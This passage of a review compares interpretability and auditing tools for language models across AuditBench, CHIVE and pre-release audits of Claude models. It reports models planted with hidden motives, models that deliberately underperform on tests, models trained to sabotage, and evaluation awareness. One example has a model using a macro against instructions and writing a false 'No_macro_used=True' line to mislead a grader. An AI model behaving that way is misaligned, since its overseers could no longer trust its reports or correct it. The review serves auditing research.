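- A Llama replica of the model with the reward-model motive admitted to 16 of its 52 habits over 100 questions, compared with two without the adapter. It never stated the motive. The NLA had the opposite strength in its version of the game, where it revealed the motive but not more habits.
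- Two models from a UK AI Security Institute game deliberately underperformed on tests, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some behaviour of this kind. So did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't underperform.

The last comparison shows why a single report from the adapter is weak evidence. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate, especially on the base model, where the adapter often reports behaviours from its training set. Adding the harmless roles to its training reduced correct reports on AuditBench's harmful models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because this had biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

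The adapter can still report some behaviours that the base model already had. In two tests, the researchers used an AuditBench model as the base and never trained the adapter to report the model's planted behaviour. The model described that behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers with the adapter, and in none without it. When the same behaviours were added after the adapter's training, the rates were 22% and 26%.

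The adapter seems to bring out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Larger models benefit more. With an adapter, the rate of correct reports on new copies was 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, both stayed below 10%. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim this is introspection in the strict sense.

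### Behaviours that nobody planted

The CHIVE pipeline finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests its causes by editing prompts, so researchers can use it to test tools on natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The table gives the predictors' AUC on 1,294 such questions, where guessing would score 0.5.

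| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. Neither more tool calls nor a night of automatic prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5 made a difference.

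The predictors did use the tools' explanations. In one conversation, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text. The NLA's explanations never mentioned this limitation, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate that a reminder about what chatbots do would change the recommendation. In another, Gemma had to look up the goals of an unnamed Twitch streamer and entered "xqc", which it had copied from the settings of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the setting would have no effect.

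The NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only three of 479 edits that had an effect. This may be the main difference from planted behaviours, where an unexpected concept can be enough to identify the answer. In a natural case, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, but so are many things that aren't the cause.

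Karvonen and colleagues used four published NLA case studies to test whether NLAs suggest ideas that nobody would have had otherwise. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five hypotheses. The cause that the NLA had suggested was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts for every case and model. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which could have made guessing easier, but the result casts doubt on how much the NLA contributed.

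CHIVE's behaviours are mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might do better on more elaborate ones. The test also measures only whether tools help to predict the effects of edits, not whether they help to answer other questions, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

### Cost and access

The tools differ greatly in how much compute they need. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for the reinforcement learning alone. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE takes much less compute to run. An introspection adapter takes little compute to apply to many versions of the same model, but someone must first train hundreds of copies.

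| Tool | Success compared with the baseline | Access needed | Main cost | Typical false lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% on AuditBench | Chat | The agent's time | Real quirks that nobody planted |
| Text completion with a second model | 58.0% on AuditBench | Raw text generation | Many samples | Not measured |
| SAE | Little or no gain | Activations | Training the dictionary | Relevant features with no clear link to the behaviour |
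| NLA | 12–15% against under 3% in the reward-model game, no gain in CHIVE | Activations, and weights to train it | Training, and 500 tokens per activation | Invented details |
| Introspection adapter | 59% on AuditBench | Weights, and a shared base model | Hundreds of fine-tuned copies | Behaviours from its training set |
| Editing the prompt and resampling | Provides the answers in CHIVE | Sampling | About $2 per behaviour | Edits that change several things at once |

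None of these studies tested a trained editor. AuditBench computes its steering vectors by subtracting activations, not by training a network to produce them. CHIVE excludes every tool that intervenes on the model, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. An auditor could use an editor such as HyperSteer to push a model towards admitting what it does, but the false confessions under honesty steering suggest this would need careful checking.

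### Audits before release

Anthropic already uses some of these tools on models before releasing them. To test Claude 4 in 2025, it built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, and it found what the researchers call a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4 itself. Karvonen and colleagues cite later audits, of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, that also used interpretability tools to look inside the models for things that didn't appear in their output, such as a suspicion that they were being tested.

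The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 has the best-documented checks. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to the language well before the model used it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The auditors therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. This is strong support because the check didn't depend on the NLA.

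In another case, a calculation tool gave the answer 492, but Opus correctly reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the sum in advance. The auditors checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result. SAEs were useful here, although the graph is also only an estimate of the model's computation.

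Claims about what a model suspects are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus's responses and counted Opus as aware of being evaluated if the NLA's explanation of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Explanations that only named the benchmark also counted, so some of the 26% may reflect Opus recognising a familiar kind of problem rather than suspecting a trap.

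The researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise. Steering Opus towards the idea of being tested raised it, but this result is less informative because the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The measure also missed cases in a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, where it showed less awareness than Opus openly expressed.

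Auditors of Claude Mythos Preview examined a script in which the model had used a macro against instructions and included the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false, so the NLA adds only a claim about why the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most such case studies don't separate what the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

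Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit process as a whole in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag two harmless ones. Because it included harmless models, this is one of the few tests that could have detected a false accusation. But it included only two, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.
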